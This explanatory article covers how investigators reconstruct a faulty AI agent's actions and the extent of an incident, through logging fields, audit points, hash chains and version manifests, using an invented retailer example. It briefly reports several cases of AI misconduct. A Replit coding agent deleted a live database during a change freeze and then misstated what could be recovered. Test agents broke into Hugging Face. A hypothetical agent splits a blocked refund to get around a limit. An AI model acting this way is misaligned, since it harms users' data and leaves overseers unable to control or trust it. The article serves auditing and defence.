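# Reconstructing what a faulty AI agent did: action trails and the extent of an incident

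## What investigators must find out after an agent fails

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can act on other computer systems as well as produce text. Companies use agents to answer customers, issue refunds, update accounts and write code. When an agent turns out to be faulty, its operators switch it off, which prevents further errors but does not undo earlier ones. The agent has already sent refunds and changed records, and other programs may have used the new values. Incident reconstruction means finding these errors and their effects from whatever logs exist.

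Suppose a customer writes to a shop to say that a parcel never arrived. The harness, which is the code around the model, builds a prompt from the shop's instructions, the customer's message and a description of the available tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a reply or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "look up this customer's last order". The model cannot access the order database directly, so the harness carries out the request and puts the result into the next prompt. This repeats until the model returns a final reply. One full execution, from start to finish, is called a run. The order database is a receiving system, which is a system that a tool call reads or changes and that may keep its own log.

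A fault can be in the model or any other part of this arrangement. The auditing framework in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) records the complete context that the harness assembles before each model call, so that a researcher can inspect the model's input instead of guessing it from the output. For each run, it also records both the model name the researcher requested and the one the provider reports, because the requested name may not correspond to a stable underlying model. An agent version is therefore the full combination of model, prompt, tools, policies, retrieved data sources and harness code used during a run, and a change to any of these makes a new version.

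Harnesses commonly log what they do. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build harnesses, lists model calls, tool calls, memory reads and writes, and decision branches among the usual log entries, and post-incident analysis among their uses. Investigators combine these entries with the logs of the receiving systems into an action trail, the ordered record of what the agent did.

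The example used throughout is invented. A retailer runs a support agent that can read customers' accounts, issue refunds and change delivery addresses. It releases a new version to 10% of its traffic and withdraws it after 72 hours, having found that some refunds and address changes were wrong. In those 72 hours, customers started 60,000 conversations. The new version handled 6,000 of them and made 9,000 changes to the records of 4,800 customers. The old version handled the other 54,000 conversations and had access to the same databases. Nobody knows yet how many of the 9,000 changes are wrong, or which ones.

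### Blast radius, and what it is not

The blast radius of an incident is everything the incident reached: the actions of the faulty version, the people and records involved in those actions, and the later events that depended on them. Engineers use the term in two senses. Slides from Amazon Web Services (2025) define it as the greatest impact that a system failure or a faulty change might have, which is a property of a design that engineers can work out before anything fails. *Blast Radius* (2021), a blog post on an earlier Amazon talk, quotes a journalist's simpler definition, "the extent of an incident's impact". Investigators need the blast radius in this second sense, which covers the impact an incident actually had.

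Investigators need to distinguish between what the agent touched and what was affected. The agent touched a record if it read or changed it. A record or person is affected if the agent's actions result in an error, exposure or harm. Most of the 4,800 customers whose records changed may have received the refund they were due, in which case the agent touched their records but the customers were not affected. A customer can also be affected without the agent touching their record. For example, the agent may write a customer's new address into the wrong account without ever opening that customer's record. The old address then stays on file, and the customer's next parcel will go there.

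An agent's permissions are a poor measure of how much it actually affected. *The Pre-Launch Blast Radius Inventory*, a practitioner's blog post, recommends that teams list, before launch, every external system the agent can reach, the credential it uses there, the worst effect each tool could have and where the audit trail is stored. Investigators can use this list on the first day to see where to look, but it describes only what the agent could have done. The retailer's agent could have changed any customer's account, and it changed 4,800. If the retailer relied on permissions to determine who was affected, it would write to all its customers about a fault that did not affect most of them.

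Permissions can also understate the damage, which is easier to overlook. For example, if the warehouse software prints its labels from the address field, a wrong address entered by the agent will send a parcel to the wrong place, even though the agent has no access to the warehouse system.

Finding the root cause is separate from finding the blast radius, which is the list of what the failure affected. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), from the US standards institute NIST, has separate recommendations for establishing the sequence of events and the assets involved in each, for finding the underlying causes, and for estimating impact and scope, an estimate that responders should then review and refine. NIST wrote with attacks in mind, but the same division applies to faulty agents. If the retailer's engineers discover that someone reworded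 the refund instructions in the prompt, they know why refunds went wrong but still cannot name one customer who received a wrong one. Investigators can also identify many of the wrong refunds before they know the cause, by checking refunds against the orders they belong to.

Each finding helps investigators reach the other. Once they know the cause, they can limit the search to conversations that could have triggered it. But this can make the search too narrow. The retailer has both wrong refunds and wrong addresses, and the cause of the wrong refunds may have nothing to do with the wrong addresses.

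Repair comes later and draws on the list, but fixing an item does not remove it from the list. A customer whose address the retailer has since corrected remains part of the blast radius, because the parcel sent before the correction is still missing. Repair can also hinder the investigation, since a correction may overwrite the wrong value that would have shown what the agent did, so a careful team copies the record before fixing it.

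### Four questions, in order

An investigation into the extent of an incident has to answer four questions:

1. Which actions did the faulty version take?
2. Which people and records did those actions touch, and which of them are affected?
3. What did other systems, other agents and people do with the outputs?
4. How sure can the investigators be that the list is complete?

The order matters because each answer depends on the previous one. If a refund is missing from the list of actions, the customer who received it will be missing from the list of people, and investigators will also miss whatever happened to that customer afterwards.

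For the retailer, investigators must first separate the 6,000 relevant conversations from the 54,000 that ran alongside them, because a search by date alone returns all 60,000. They then trace the 9,000 changes to 4,800 customers. All of these customers start in a candidate set, which contains everyone who could be affected, based on the evidence. Some move to a confirmed set as investigators show that they were affected. Investigators also need to review conversations in which the agent changed nothing, since it may have told the customer something false about a refund or a deadline, and the customer may have relied on it.

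The effects then spread beyond the agent. A warehouse ships to the new address, an accounting program books the refund, and a second agent that looks for customers who claim too many refunds flags the account. None of these systems malfunctioned, so an investigator who looks only for malfunctions will miss them all.

The question investigators can most easily leave out is whether their evidence is complete, because a long list of cases looks finished. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a measure of how much of a run the log covers cannot by itself distinguish a step that never happened from one that happened but was not logged. If the retailer's log shows no wrong refund for a customer, that is good evidence that none was made only to the extent that the log would have recorded one.

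Nian and colleagues frame the aftermath of a failure somewhat differently. In their example, an enterprise agent reads customer records, queries an outside service, then drafts and sends an email. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it should not have. Nian and colleagues ask what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. These questions all concern that one email. To determine the extent of the incident, investigators must also check the other emails that the same version sent, including those to recipients who have not complained, perhaps because they have not noticed a problem. In practice, investigators usually examine the reported case first, since someone has to report a problem before anyone starts looking, but it is a mistake to end the investigation there.

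### Why an agent is harder to trace than a software bug

If a line of code in a conventional program miscalculates refunds on discounted orders, it does so on every discounted order. An engineer can read the line, identify the condition that triggers the error, and search the database for orders that meet it. The results are roughly the list of affected customers. This method doesn't work for every bug (faults that depend on timing are notoriously hard to trace), but it works often enough that engineers try it first.

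It works badly for agents, because the sequence of steps is not in the code. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 widely used products by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, included only systems that can choose among tools and reliably make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions. The model's output at each step determines the next tool call, and the result of that call changes the prompt for the following step. Models also usually choose their words partly at random, so one customer can get a correct refund while another with the same complaint gets twice as much. There may be no condition to search for, so investigators have to look at what each run did.

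The faulty runs may not stand out either. AAIF's *Agent observability*, an industry guide to monitoring agents, notes that a run can return a clean status code and raise no error even though the agent called the wrong tool or worked from stale data. Searching the error logs, as investigators would naturally do first with ordinary software, would miss these runs. The action that somebody eventually notices may also be the last of several wrong actions in a run. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer who has written about automated incident response, told TechTarget for *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) that an agent can make one wrong decision and then make matters worse by acting on it.

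The agent's valid credentials also make the extent of the incident harder to establish. Investigators of a break-in look for traces that a legitimate user would not leave. In NIST's wider Cybersecurity Framework, the item on estimating an incident's magnitude, which Cloudaware's *RS.AN-08* reproduces, includes searching other potential targets for these "indicators of compromise". A faulty agent leaves none, because it logged in with a valid account and had permission to issue refunds. Its wrong refunds look the same as its right ones in the payment system.

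Often the account an agent uses is not its own. In January 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, a not-for-profit body, asked 228 IT and security professionals about the identities their agents use. According to its report, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 43% of organisations rely on shared service accounts and 31% let agents operate under the identities of human users. Some 68% could not clearly tell agent activity from human activity. Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, paid for the survey, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. If the retailer's human staff and the old and new versions of its agent all issue refunds through one account, the payment log lists every refund under the same name.

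Investigators may also have to search many systems. TechTarget lists customer databases, ticketing systems, code repositories and financial software among the things that companies now connect to agents, and each may have its own log, its own way of numbering customers and its own date for deleting old entries. Even the agent software can have several logs. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system of cooperating agents in which each agent writes its own log, so following one request means joining the logs of all the agents it reached. Nian and colleagues observe that when someone copies an agent's output into a report or a ticketing system, the record of which run produced it tends to be lost. Where several vendors are involved, each may hold only part of the trace. *The Pre-Launch Blast Radius Inventory* is probably right that the answers are mostly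 in systems that other teams own, which puts the people who built the agent in an awkward position.

The largest recent poll on whether organisations could do this work comes from ISACA, a professional association for people in IT audit, security and governance. *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* (2026) reports that 43% of the more than 3,400 professionals polled were completely or fairly confident that their organisation could investigate a serious incident with an AI system and explain it to leadership or regulators. The question covered all AI systems, not just agents, and it measured confidence, which may exceed ability.

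The research firm Enterprise Management Associates asked a more concrete question in a smaller survey, commissioned by Cequence Security, a vendor in this market. It surveyed 202 technology and security leaders, all of whom, according to TechInformed, worked at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents. Just over 46% said they could not easily produce a complete audit trail of one agent's activity over the previous 30 days, as Mascellino reported in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (2026). The retailer's 72 hours fall well within those 30 days, and even a complete trail for the agent would not show what the warehouse did with the addresses.

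Some of the shortfall comes from the products themselves. Staufer and colleagues reviewed the public documentation of 30 agents, as of the end of 2025, and found detailed action traces in 10. For many of the agents that businesses use to automate workflows, they could not tell from public information whether customers can monitor individual runs.

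## What has to be recorded for each action, and by whom

Investigators can search only the records that somebody arranged to keep before the agent failed. For an agent that acts through tools, the basic record covers a single tool call. Suppose the new version of the retailer's agent refunds a customer £40 for a parcel that never arrived. The table lists what a full record of this call would contain, and which of the four questions becomes harder to answer if a field is missing.

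| Field | Value for this refund | What investigators lose without it |
|---|---|---|
| Run identifier | run 7741 | Which actions: they cannot link the refund to its conversation |
| Parent-run identifier | none, because no other run started this one | Later effects: they miss what a second agent did on this agent's instructions |
| Version identifier | support agent, version 2 | Which actions: they cannot separate the new version's 6,000 conversations from the other 54,000 |
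| Acting identity | the support agent's own account | Which actions: the agent's refunds look like those of human staff |
| Person acted for | customer 20318 | People affected: they miss customers whose request changed somebody else's record |
| Tool name and arguments | issue refund, order 55102, £40 | People affected: they know that a refund happened, but not to whom or for how much |
| Time | 14:02:07 | Later effects: they cannot tell whether another system acted before or after the change |
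| Approval or policy decision | allowed, under the £50 limit | People affected: they cannot tell an unauthorised refund from an approved one |
| Result returned | accepted | Which actions: they cannot tell refunds from failed attempts |
| Identifier that the payment system also stores | a key that the harness generated | Later effects and completeness: they cannot match the call to the payment log |

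The person acted for has to be recorded separately from the arguments, because the arguments may point to the wrong customer. If the agent writes a new address into the wrong account, the arguments contain only that account's number, and the customer who asked for the change appears only in the field for the person acted for.

The approval field matters because the same action can be right or wrong depending on who allowed it. A £40 refund on a £20 order is an error if the agent chose the amount, but may be correct if a supervisor agreed to it as compensation. Existing records often omit approvals. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe an earlier study that replayed recorded agent runs through a program that checks rules about sequences of events. The records rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, which is partly why the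 program flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs.

### A call that times out but succeeds

The result field can be wrong, because a refund can go through without the harness receiving confirmation. Suppose the harness sends the request and waits ten seconds. The payment system pays the customer but takes twelve seconds to reply, and by then the harness has logged a timeout. The harness reports the refund as failed in the next prompt, so the model requests it again, and this time the reply arrives promptly. The harness log now shows one failed and one successful refund of £40, but the customer has received £80.

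A good record therefore marks a call as attempted when the harness sends it, as accepted when the receiving system confirms it, and its effect as completed when the money has moved or the data has changed. Investigators who count only accepted calls miss the first refund, while those who count every attempt include timeouts where nothing happened. Even an accepted refund may not be completed, for example if the customer's bank rejects it the next day.

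The harness has to generate an identifier, called an idempotency key, before it sends the request, and the payment system has to store it. The payment system's own reference number comes with the reply, so the harness doesn't receive it if the request times out. If the harness automatically resends a request with the same key, the payment system returns the first result instead of paying again. But if the model requests the refund again, the harness usually creates a new key. The payment log will then show two refunds with two keys, and investigators can match each refund to an attempt in the harness log.

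Shah and Kathrotia cite work in which an agent that retried, replanned or resumed after a crash could use one human approval several times, because each attempt received a new single-use token. They recommend recording how many times the agent has used each approval.

### Harness, gateway and receiving system

The harness is well placed to record each action because it executes the tool call and can attach the run and version to the record. Shah and Kathrotia argue that a model may misreport what it read or why it acted, so harness code, rather than the model, should write each entry to a store that the agent cannot modify.

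However, a harness log records only what passes through the harness. It contains the payment system's reply, or a timeout, but not what happened to the refund afterwards. It can also miss the effects of a tool that allows many kinds of action. If an agent can run commands on a server, for example, the harness may log only the command that starts a script, while the script may change hundreds of records.

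Some companies also route their agents' traffic through a gateway, a separate program that applies the same rules to every agent. Its log can cover agents whose developers never set up logging. But it covers only what passes through the gateway, as Wang (2026) acknowledges in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a post for TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway. Planning, retrieval and tool use inside the agent's own software need separate logging, as do calls that bypass the gateway. The retailer's gateway would have a copy of the refund request, but would have the version number only if the harness had included it.

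The payment system's log is the best evidence of which actions took effect. It includes the refund whose reply came too late, and any refunds that a script issued. But an ordinary payment log records an account name, an amount and a time, and doesn't show which run or version issued a refund unless the harness passes an identifier along. Many systems also keep no log of reads, so if the agent opened a customer's record without changing it, the only trace may be in the harness log.

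A team that can maintain only two of these logs should probably keep the harness log, which identifies the version, and the receiving system's log, which shows whether the money moved.

### What OpenTelemetry captures by default

Many teams will use OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that provides common formats for logging what software does, instead of designing their own record. Its semantic conventions are agreed field names that let products from different vendors read the same logs. The basic unit is a span, which describes one operation and includes its start and end times and identifiers that link it to the operation that started it. A span for a tool call therefore already shows when the call happened and where it fell within the run.

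OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends recording the name of the tool called and, if available, an identifier for the call. The arguments and result are opt-in, so the logging software omits them unless a developer switches them on. Instructions, user messages and model outputs are also off by default, because they are often large and may contain sensitive data.

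OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds an agent identifier, an agent version and a conversation identifier, which software should record when it has them. The version is a free-form label such as "1.0.0" or a date. If somebody rewords the prompt without changing the label, two different versions of the agent will have the same label.

With these defaults, the retailer would have a list of refund calls with their times and, if the developers had supplied a label, the version that made each one. The list would not include the customers, orders, amounts or results. The retailer could therefore count the new version's attempted refunds but could not identify anyone who received one.

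Switching on the optional fields would fix most of this, but the conventions for tool calls have no field for an approval, the person the agent was acting for or the receiving system's reference. A commentary by TinyFish attributes the pattern to the conventions being written for developers, who want to know which software ran, while auditors also want to know who authorised it and under what constraints. Developers can add their own fields, but they have to do so before the incident.

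The conventions are also still changing. OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, a short notice at the old address, directs readers to a separate repository for generative AI, and the details above come from the text before that move. Wang dates the move to June 2026 and found that on 21 August the new repository was still marked "Development" and had no official release. Capturing prompts and responses was still opt-in. A team should note which edition its logs follow, since a search covering several months may otherwise use a field name that has changed.

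### Five conditions for an audit

Another way to decide what to record is to start from the verdict an auditor needs to reach. Nian and colleagues set out five conditions for a defensible verdict on an agent's action. The auditor must be able to establish what happened (action recoverability), in what context (lifecycle coverage), whether it complied with policy (policy checkability), who or what was responsible (responsibility attribution), and whether the evidence is trustworthy (evidence integrity).

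Action recoverability has two separate measures: how many of the relevant actions appear in the log, and how many of the necessary fields survive for each one. A log with OpenTelemetry's default settings could score perfectly on the first and badly on the second, because it would list every refund call without its arguments.

Lifecycle coverage means recording retries, fallbacks, approvals and handovers between agents as separate stages, which ordinary traces seldom do. Suppose the retailer's agent requests an £80 refund, a rule blocks it because the limit is £50, and the agent then issues two £40 refunds. Each refund looks acceptable on its own, but the blocked request shows that the agent got around the limit. The log therefore has to include actions that never took effect.

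Nian and colleagues give policy checkability a precise form for rules that a program can check, such as "this tool requires prior approval from the user". When a rule is checked against a log, either the agent complied, the agent violated the rule, or the log is not enough to tell. They prove, with what they admit is a simple argument, that if a field the rule requires is missing from every step that could bear on the rule, the log is never enough to tell, however many events it contains. If the retailer requires a supervisor's approval for refunds above £50 and its log has no approval field, recording more events without that field will never show which of those refunds broke the rule.

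Attributing responsibility for an action means tracing it from the user through the agent to the tool and the outside service. If one agent delegates a task to another, a log of the second agent's calls shows what executed the action but not what initiated it, so the log also has to include the parent-run identifier.

Nian and colleagues support their framework with measurements from three sources. The most useful measurements are of Aegis, a program that intercepts tool calls before they execute. It stores the tool's name, the full arguments, the output, the time and the policy decision, which covers most of the fields in the refund record. Across 1,000 calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. It recorded the immediate executor of an action but not the full chain of delegation behind it.

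A scan of six well-known open-source agent projects found 617 security problems, 269 of them critical. Most involved tools that accept unchecked input from the model. Nian and colleagues infer that such systems are unlikely to produce trustworthy records. This does not follow directly, because the harness can log a refund amount correctly even if the refund tool is insecure and accepts any amount.

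They also report on a method for cases where the logs are gone. It adds a statistical pattern to the wording of each agent's output, which an auditor with the right key can use to identify which agent wrote which passage. The method attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly across the tested arrangements of agents, though accuracy was only 21.5% to 24.5% in a separate test that removed all agent identifiers. The method works only on text, so it might show which agent wrote a note in the retailer's ticketing system, but not whether a refund happened.

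### Whether investigators need the prompts and the reasoning

To establish the extent of an incident, investigators need to know who received each refund, how much it was, and whether the order justified it. None of this depends on the reasoning that the model writes before it acts. Some teams try to log everything, including that reasoning and every full prompt, but investigators seldom need this much to establish the extent.

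The retailer should still keep the messages on both sides of each conversation. A reply to a customer is itself an action, and if it gives a false deadline, the reply is the only evidence. If a customer asked for delivery to number 14 and the agent entered number 41, nothing in the address database looks wrong, and only the customer's message shows the error. The messages take up much less space than the full prompts, because each prompt repeats the instructions, the tool descriptions and the conversation so far.

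To explain why the agent acted, or to replay its decision, an investigator needs the exact input the model received, which can differ from the conversation. When a conversation grows too long, many harnesses replace older messages with a summary, a step called compaction. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which compaction preserved, on average, only 17% of the constraints users had set. A customer might write "don't refund the old card, I've cancelled it", and the summary might omit this. An investigator who reads the full conversation would conclude that the model ignored the customer, when the instruction was no longer in its input.

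Even the exact text may not be enough, because the server that runs a model often keeps intermediate results from text it has already processed, to avoid repeating the work. In another study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, the harness returned an agent to an earlier point and removed the abandoned steps from the prompt, but the server kept its intermediate results from those steps. The retained results changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases.

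For this reason Shah and Kathrotia propose that the harness write a record at eight points where information moves into or out of the model's context:

| Audit point | What happens | What the harness records |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | A tool result or web page enters the prompt | Its source, how far to trust it, and how sensitive it is |
| Context assembly | The harness loads instructions, tool descriptions and stored memories | A fingerprint of each item |
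| Compaction | A summary replaces older messages | Which constraints and identifiers survived, and where the full text is |
| Memory write | The agent saves a note for later runs | Who wrote it, from what source, and whether anyone verified it |
| Consolidation | The harness merges saved notes | The notes it merged and any it replaced |
| Action | The agent calls a tool | The tool, arguments, approval, number of uses and time |
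| Rollback | The harness restores an earlier state | Which state it restored, and which effects had already happened |
| Delegation | One agent gives a task to another | The task, the permissions and the result |

The researchers tested the scheme on 240 multi-step runs, half of which contained a planted fault of one of six kinds. With the scheme's records, they detected 98.3% of the faults and traced the same proportion to the step responsible, without flagging any fault-free runs. With logs in the style of OpenTelemetry's conventions, they detected 23.3% of the faults and flagged 35% of the fault-free runs. With a log of tool calls alone, they detected 16.7% of the faults. When they removed the fields that link each piece of text to its source from the scheme's records, the share of faults traced to the right step fell from 98.3% to 48.3%.

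The size of the advantage is partly due to the design of the test. Shah and Kathrotia chose faults of the kind their extra fields record, such as a constraint lost in a summary. The test does not measure how common such faults are in deployed agents.

The poor result for the tool-call log is also weak evidence about whether such a log can establish an incident's extent, because the test measured whether a log reveals that something went wrong and at which step. A log of the retailer's tool calls might fail that test but still list every refund with its customer and amount, which investigators could compare with the orders. If the retailer has to choose, it should first make sure its records of tool calls and messages are complete, and add the other audit points later. None of the eight points depends on the model's written reasoning.

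### Why the agent's own account is weak evidence

An agent's own account of what it did may be unreliable. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was testing a coding agent from the software company Replit when it deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent said that it had run unauthorised commands and that he could not restore the data with a rollback.

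In a post from 19 July, quoted in an AI Incident Database report, Lemkin said the agent claimed to have destroyed all versions of the database, but the rollback worked. The trade publication The Stack noted that Replit's quick-start guide described a feature for returning to an earlier checkpoint. The agent's confession to the deletion was broadly accurate, but it was wrong about how much Lemkin had lost, which is what matters for the extent of an incident. Lemkin told Fortune that he would have challenged the agent's account had he known what he knows now.

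An agent's own account of what it did is unreliable because the agent normally has no private record of its actions. When someone asks what it did, the harness puts the question into a new prompt along with whatever history remains, and the model generates an answer. If compaction removed a step, the answer may omit the step or include an invented one. A leading question may also produce an admission that no log supports. Investigators can use the answer as a hint about where to look, but they should not add or remove a case because of it.

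### What hash chaining can and cannot prove

Logs can be wrong too, and engineers have a standard way to reveal tampering. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and even a small change to the text produces a different one. In a hash chain, the fingerprint of each record depends on the record before it:

$$h_i = H(r_i, h_{i-1})$$

Here $r_i$ is the content of record $i$, $H$ is the hash function and $h_{i-1}$ is the fingerprint of the previous record. If someone changes a refund from £80 to £40 in record 500, its fingerprint no longer matches the one used to compute record 501's fingerprint. Deleting or reordering records in the middle of the chain also causes a mismatch.

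Nian and colleagues rank the protection of logs on a scale from 0 to 3. At level 0, anyone with access can edit an entry unnoticed. Level 1 logs accept only additions, level 2 logs use hash chains, and level 3 adds digital signatures, so an outsider can verify the log without relying on the system that produced it. Signatures help because someone who controls the whole log can change a record in a simple chain and recalculate every later hash.

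No level on this scale reveals an action that the software never logged. If the harness fails to log a refund, the next record links to the previous one and the chain is still intact. Shah and Kathrotia acknowledge that an attacker could steer the agent towards an unlogged channel or overflow the log's buffer, and they treat unlogged channels as an open problem. An ordinary fault may involve no attacker, and a missing record is then more likely than a forged one. For the retailer, hash chaining would be most useful later, if a customer or regulator disputed the log.

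A second record from a different system can reveal actions missing from the first. Suppose the payment log lists 31,040 refunds from the agent's account over the 72 hours, and the harness log, for both versions together, lists 31,020, leaving twenty refunds with no matching tool call. They may come from timeouts that the harness logged as failures, from a script, or from a part of the harness that does no logging. All twenty belong in the candidate set until investigators know where they came from.

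The comparison works only if the two records are independent. If the same harness code writes both the harness's log and the gateway's, one bug can remove a refund from both, so a match between them is weak evidence that no refund is missing. The payment system's log is a better check because it is kept for the payment system's own purposes, by software that the agent's developers do not control.

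### Cost and personal data

Records of actions are small and quick to write, so the usual objection to detailed logging, that it uses too many resources, is hard to sustain for them. In Shah and Kathrotia's measurements, a record averaged 524 bytes, and writing one took a median of between 12.5 and 81.6 microseconds, depending on the audit point. At twenty records per conversation, all 60,000 of the retailer's conversations would take up about 630 megabytes.

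The objection is stronger for full prompts and for agents that work by looking at a screen. Screenshots from a thousand steps can take up hundreds of megabytes or several gigabytes, compared with about half a megabyte for the text records. Checks that call a model again, such as checking whether a summary preserved the customer's instructions, also take more computation than simple logging.

Personal data is a harder problem, because a log that can identify every affected customer must contain data about customers, most of whom the fault never affected. Teams can't leave this data out without defeating the log's purpose, but they can limit how much each record contains and who can read it. A refund record needs an order number but no name or card details. For longer content, OpenTelemetry recommends that production systems with sensitive data store that content separately, with its own access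 controls, and put only a reference in the log.

Shah and Kathrotia suggest replacing fixed identifiers with keyed hashes, which are fingerprints computed from both the text and a secret key. An ordinary hash of a customer number offers little protection, since anyone can hash every possible number and look for a match. With a keyed hash, only someone who holds the key can do this. After an incident, the retailer's investigators could use the key to hash each number in the customer database and find the affected accounts, while an engineer reading the log on a normal day would see only meaningless strings.

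This does not work for content that investigators have to read, such as a delivery address or a customer's message, so the retailer still has to decide how long to keep it. Saved memories make that decision harder. If an agent saves something from a conversation for later runs, Shah and Kathrotia would keep the original messages as long as the memory exists, which could be long after the retailer would otherwise have deleted them.

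## Which actions the faulty version took

To list what a faulty version did, investigators find the runs it handled and then collect every tool call and message from those runs. Collecting them is mostly routine if the logs contain the fields described above. Finding the runs is harder, because a team may not know which version handled a given conversation, even if it numbered every release.

### Changes that no release number records

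Developers usually give an agent a new release number when they ship new harness code, but its other parts can change between releases. Suppose the retailer released version 2 at noon on Monday and withdrew it at noon on Thursday. On Tuesday, the company that hosts the model might replace it with an updated one under the same name. Nothing would change on the retailer's own servers, because the harness reaches the model over the internet. A customer service manager might reword the refund instructions on a settings page. A program might rebuild the document index, the searchable copy of the retailer's policies that the agent consults, every midnight. On Tuesday night, it might pick up a draft returns policy saved in the wrong folder. Each change makes a new agent version that could issue wrong refunds, but the logs would still label it version 2.

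Even when the model stays the same, the rest of the combination can make a large difference. Shah and Kathrotia cite one comparison in which coding harnesses running the same model differed by a factor of up to 40 in how much text they processed per solved task, and another in which changing the harness reversed the ranking of models. Both results are reasons not to identify the version by the model's name alone, although neither is about errors like wrong refunds.

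*Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), guidance from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, lists attributes of an agent, including its code, model version, tools, skills, knowledge bases and configuration settings. It recommends recording versioned attributes such as code and model so that operators can tie behaviour to a specific state of the agent. The list doesn't mention the prompt separately, although a prompt edit is probably the easiest change to make and then forget.

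### A fingerprint for every part

A version manifest is a list of an agent's parts with a fingerprint of each, computed with the same kind of hash function that protects logs from tampering. The harness then combines them into one fingerprint:

$$v = H(m, p, t, q, d, c)$$

Here $m$ identifies the model, $p$ the prompt, $t$ the tool descriptions, $q$ the policies, $d$ the document index and $c$ the harness code. If any part changes, so does $v$. The harness stamps $v$ on every run and stores the full list once, so the stamp adds only a few bytes to each record. The retailer's manifests for version 2 might look like this, with shortened fingerprints:

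| Part | Monday afternoon | Wednesday morning |
|---|---|---|
| Model | a41 | a41 |
| Prompt | 7c2 | 7c2 |
| Tool descriptions | 0be | 0be |
| Policies | 93d | 93d |
| Document index | 19e | d03 |
| Harness code | 58a | 58a |
| Combined fingerprint | 5f8 | b66 |

If the retailer stamped its runs, investigators can select the 6,000 conversations that the new version handled. Without a stamp or any substitute, they have to review all 60,000. At five minutes per conversation, the full review takes 5,000 hours instead of 500.

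Once investigators know which part was faulty, they should search for every run that used it, because the same fault can appear in several manifests. The nightly index rebuild gives version 2 at least four combined fingerprints in 72 hours. If the reworded prompt is the cause, investigators need every run with that prompt, whichever index it used. A search for the combined fingerprint of one reported case would find only the runs from the same day.

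A fault can also be in a part that both versions share. The old version was reading the draft returns policy too, so if the draft is the cause, conversations from both versions need review. The draft entered the index at midnight on the Tuesday, halfway through the 72 hours. If conversations arrive at a steady rate, about 30,000 need review, and the old version handled 27,000 of them. The figure of 6,000 is right only if the fault is in something only the new version had.

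The harness should fingerprint the prompt template rather than the finished prompt. If the fingerprint covered the customer's name and today's date, every run would look like a new version. Whatever varies by customer, such as saved notes, should be logged with the individual run instead of in the manifest. Parts can also change during a long run, so the harness should stamp each model call, not just the start of the run.

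The model is the weakest entry, because a company that rents a model over the internet cannot compute a fingerprint of it. The company can record only the name it requested and whatever identifier the provider returns, so if the provider updates the model without changing that identifier, the manifest will not change. The Coalition for Secure AI describes a stricter arrangement, in which the agent presents a signed manifest of its model and a separate program checks that the loaded model matches. The retailer cannot run that check because it does not have access to the machine that loads the model.

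### Working out who was assigned to which version

Without a stamp, the retailer may still be able to use its rollout records. Software that releases a new version to 10% of customers often chooses them with a hash:

$$b = H(\text{customer number}, \text{rollout name}) \bmod 100$$

This places each customer in one of 100 groups, and the software sends groups 0 to 9 to the new version. A customer always lands in the same group, so investigators who know the rule and every change to the percentage can recalculate the assignments afterwards, even if nobody logged them. Applying the rule to the 60,000 conversations should identify roughly the 6,000 that the new version handled.

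It is better to record the assigned version on each run. agent-axiom's *Incident Response Playbook for Agent Systems* tells teams to preserve identifiers for the bundle (the packaged set of parts), the change that introduced it and the rollout wave that was active. One of its readiness checks is whether the team can identify the bundle and wave from a trace. For containment, the playbook accepts a partial shutdown only when the team knows precisely which bundle was active.

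Rollout records show which version a customer should have received, but the customer may have received another. If the new version was slow to respond, for example, the harness may have fallen back to the old one. Customers can also switch versions during a conversation. If a visitor logs in partway through a chat, the software might assign one group based on a temporary visitor number and then a different group based on the customer number, so the conversation contains actions by both versions. If the rollout software keeps only the latest assignment, a customer who moved from the new version back to the old one will appear never to have used the new one.

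The rollback causes a similar problem. Many systems keep a conversation on the version that started it, so withdrawing version 2 at noon on Thursday stops new conversations from reaching it but lets existing ones finish. Version 2 may still issue a refund at 12:20, and a customer who replies the next morning may start it running again. The Coalition for Secure AI gives a query for finding agents that were active in a given period. The same logic can be used to find every run that began before the period ended and had not finished when the period began. The period should end when the last run on the faulty version finished, which may be well after the rollback.

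If the rollback moves open conversations to the old version, the old version also receives their history. Suppose the new version promised a customer an £80 refund on a £40 order at 11:55, and at 12:05 the old version read that promise in the conversation and paid the refund. The refund carries the old version's stamp, but the error began with the new version. Investigators should therefore review all later actions in any conversation that the faulty version took part in.

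A team can also be mistaken about when the faulty version stopped running. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and the company published a technical report on the incident in August. All workloads using the family of research models involved were reported shut down by 23 July, but OpenAI then identified one more checkpoint, a saved copy of a model from a particular point in its training, and shut it down on 29 July. The report describes this checkpoint as low-traffic, and a copy that handles few requests is easy to overlook. The retailer might similarly have left version 2 running in a chat window that only its own staff use. To find such copies, investigators should search recent logs for the faulty manifest or any of its suspect parts, because a list of known deployments will omit forgotten ones.

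### Sub-agents and scheduled jobs

Some of the faulty version's actions take place outside its own runs. An agent may start a sub-agent, a second agent with its own prompt, to handle part of the task. Suppose both versions of the support agent pass address changes to the same sub-agent. The sub-agent has its own manifest, which is the same whichever version started the run, so a search for version 2's stamp finds the conversation but misses the address change.

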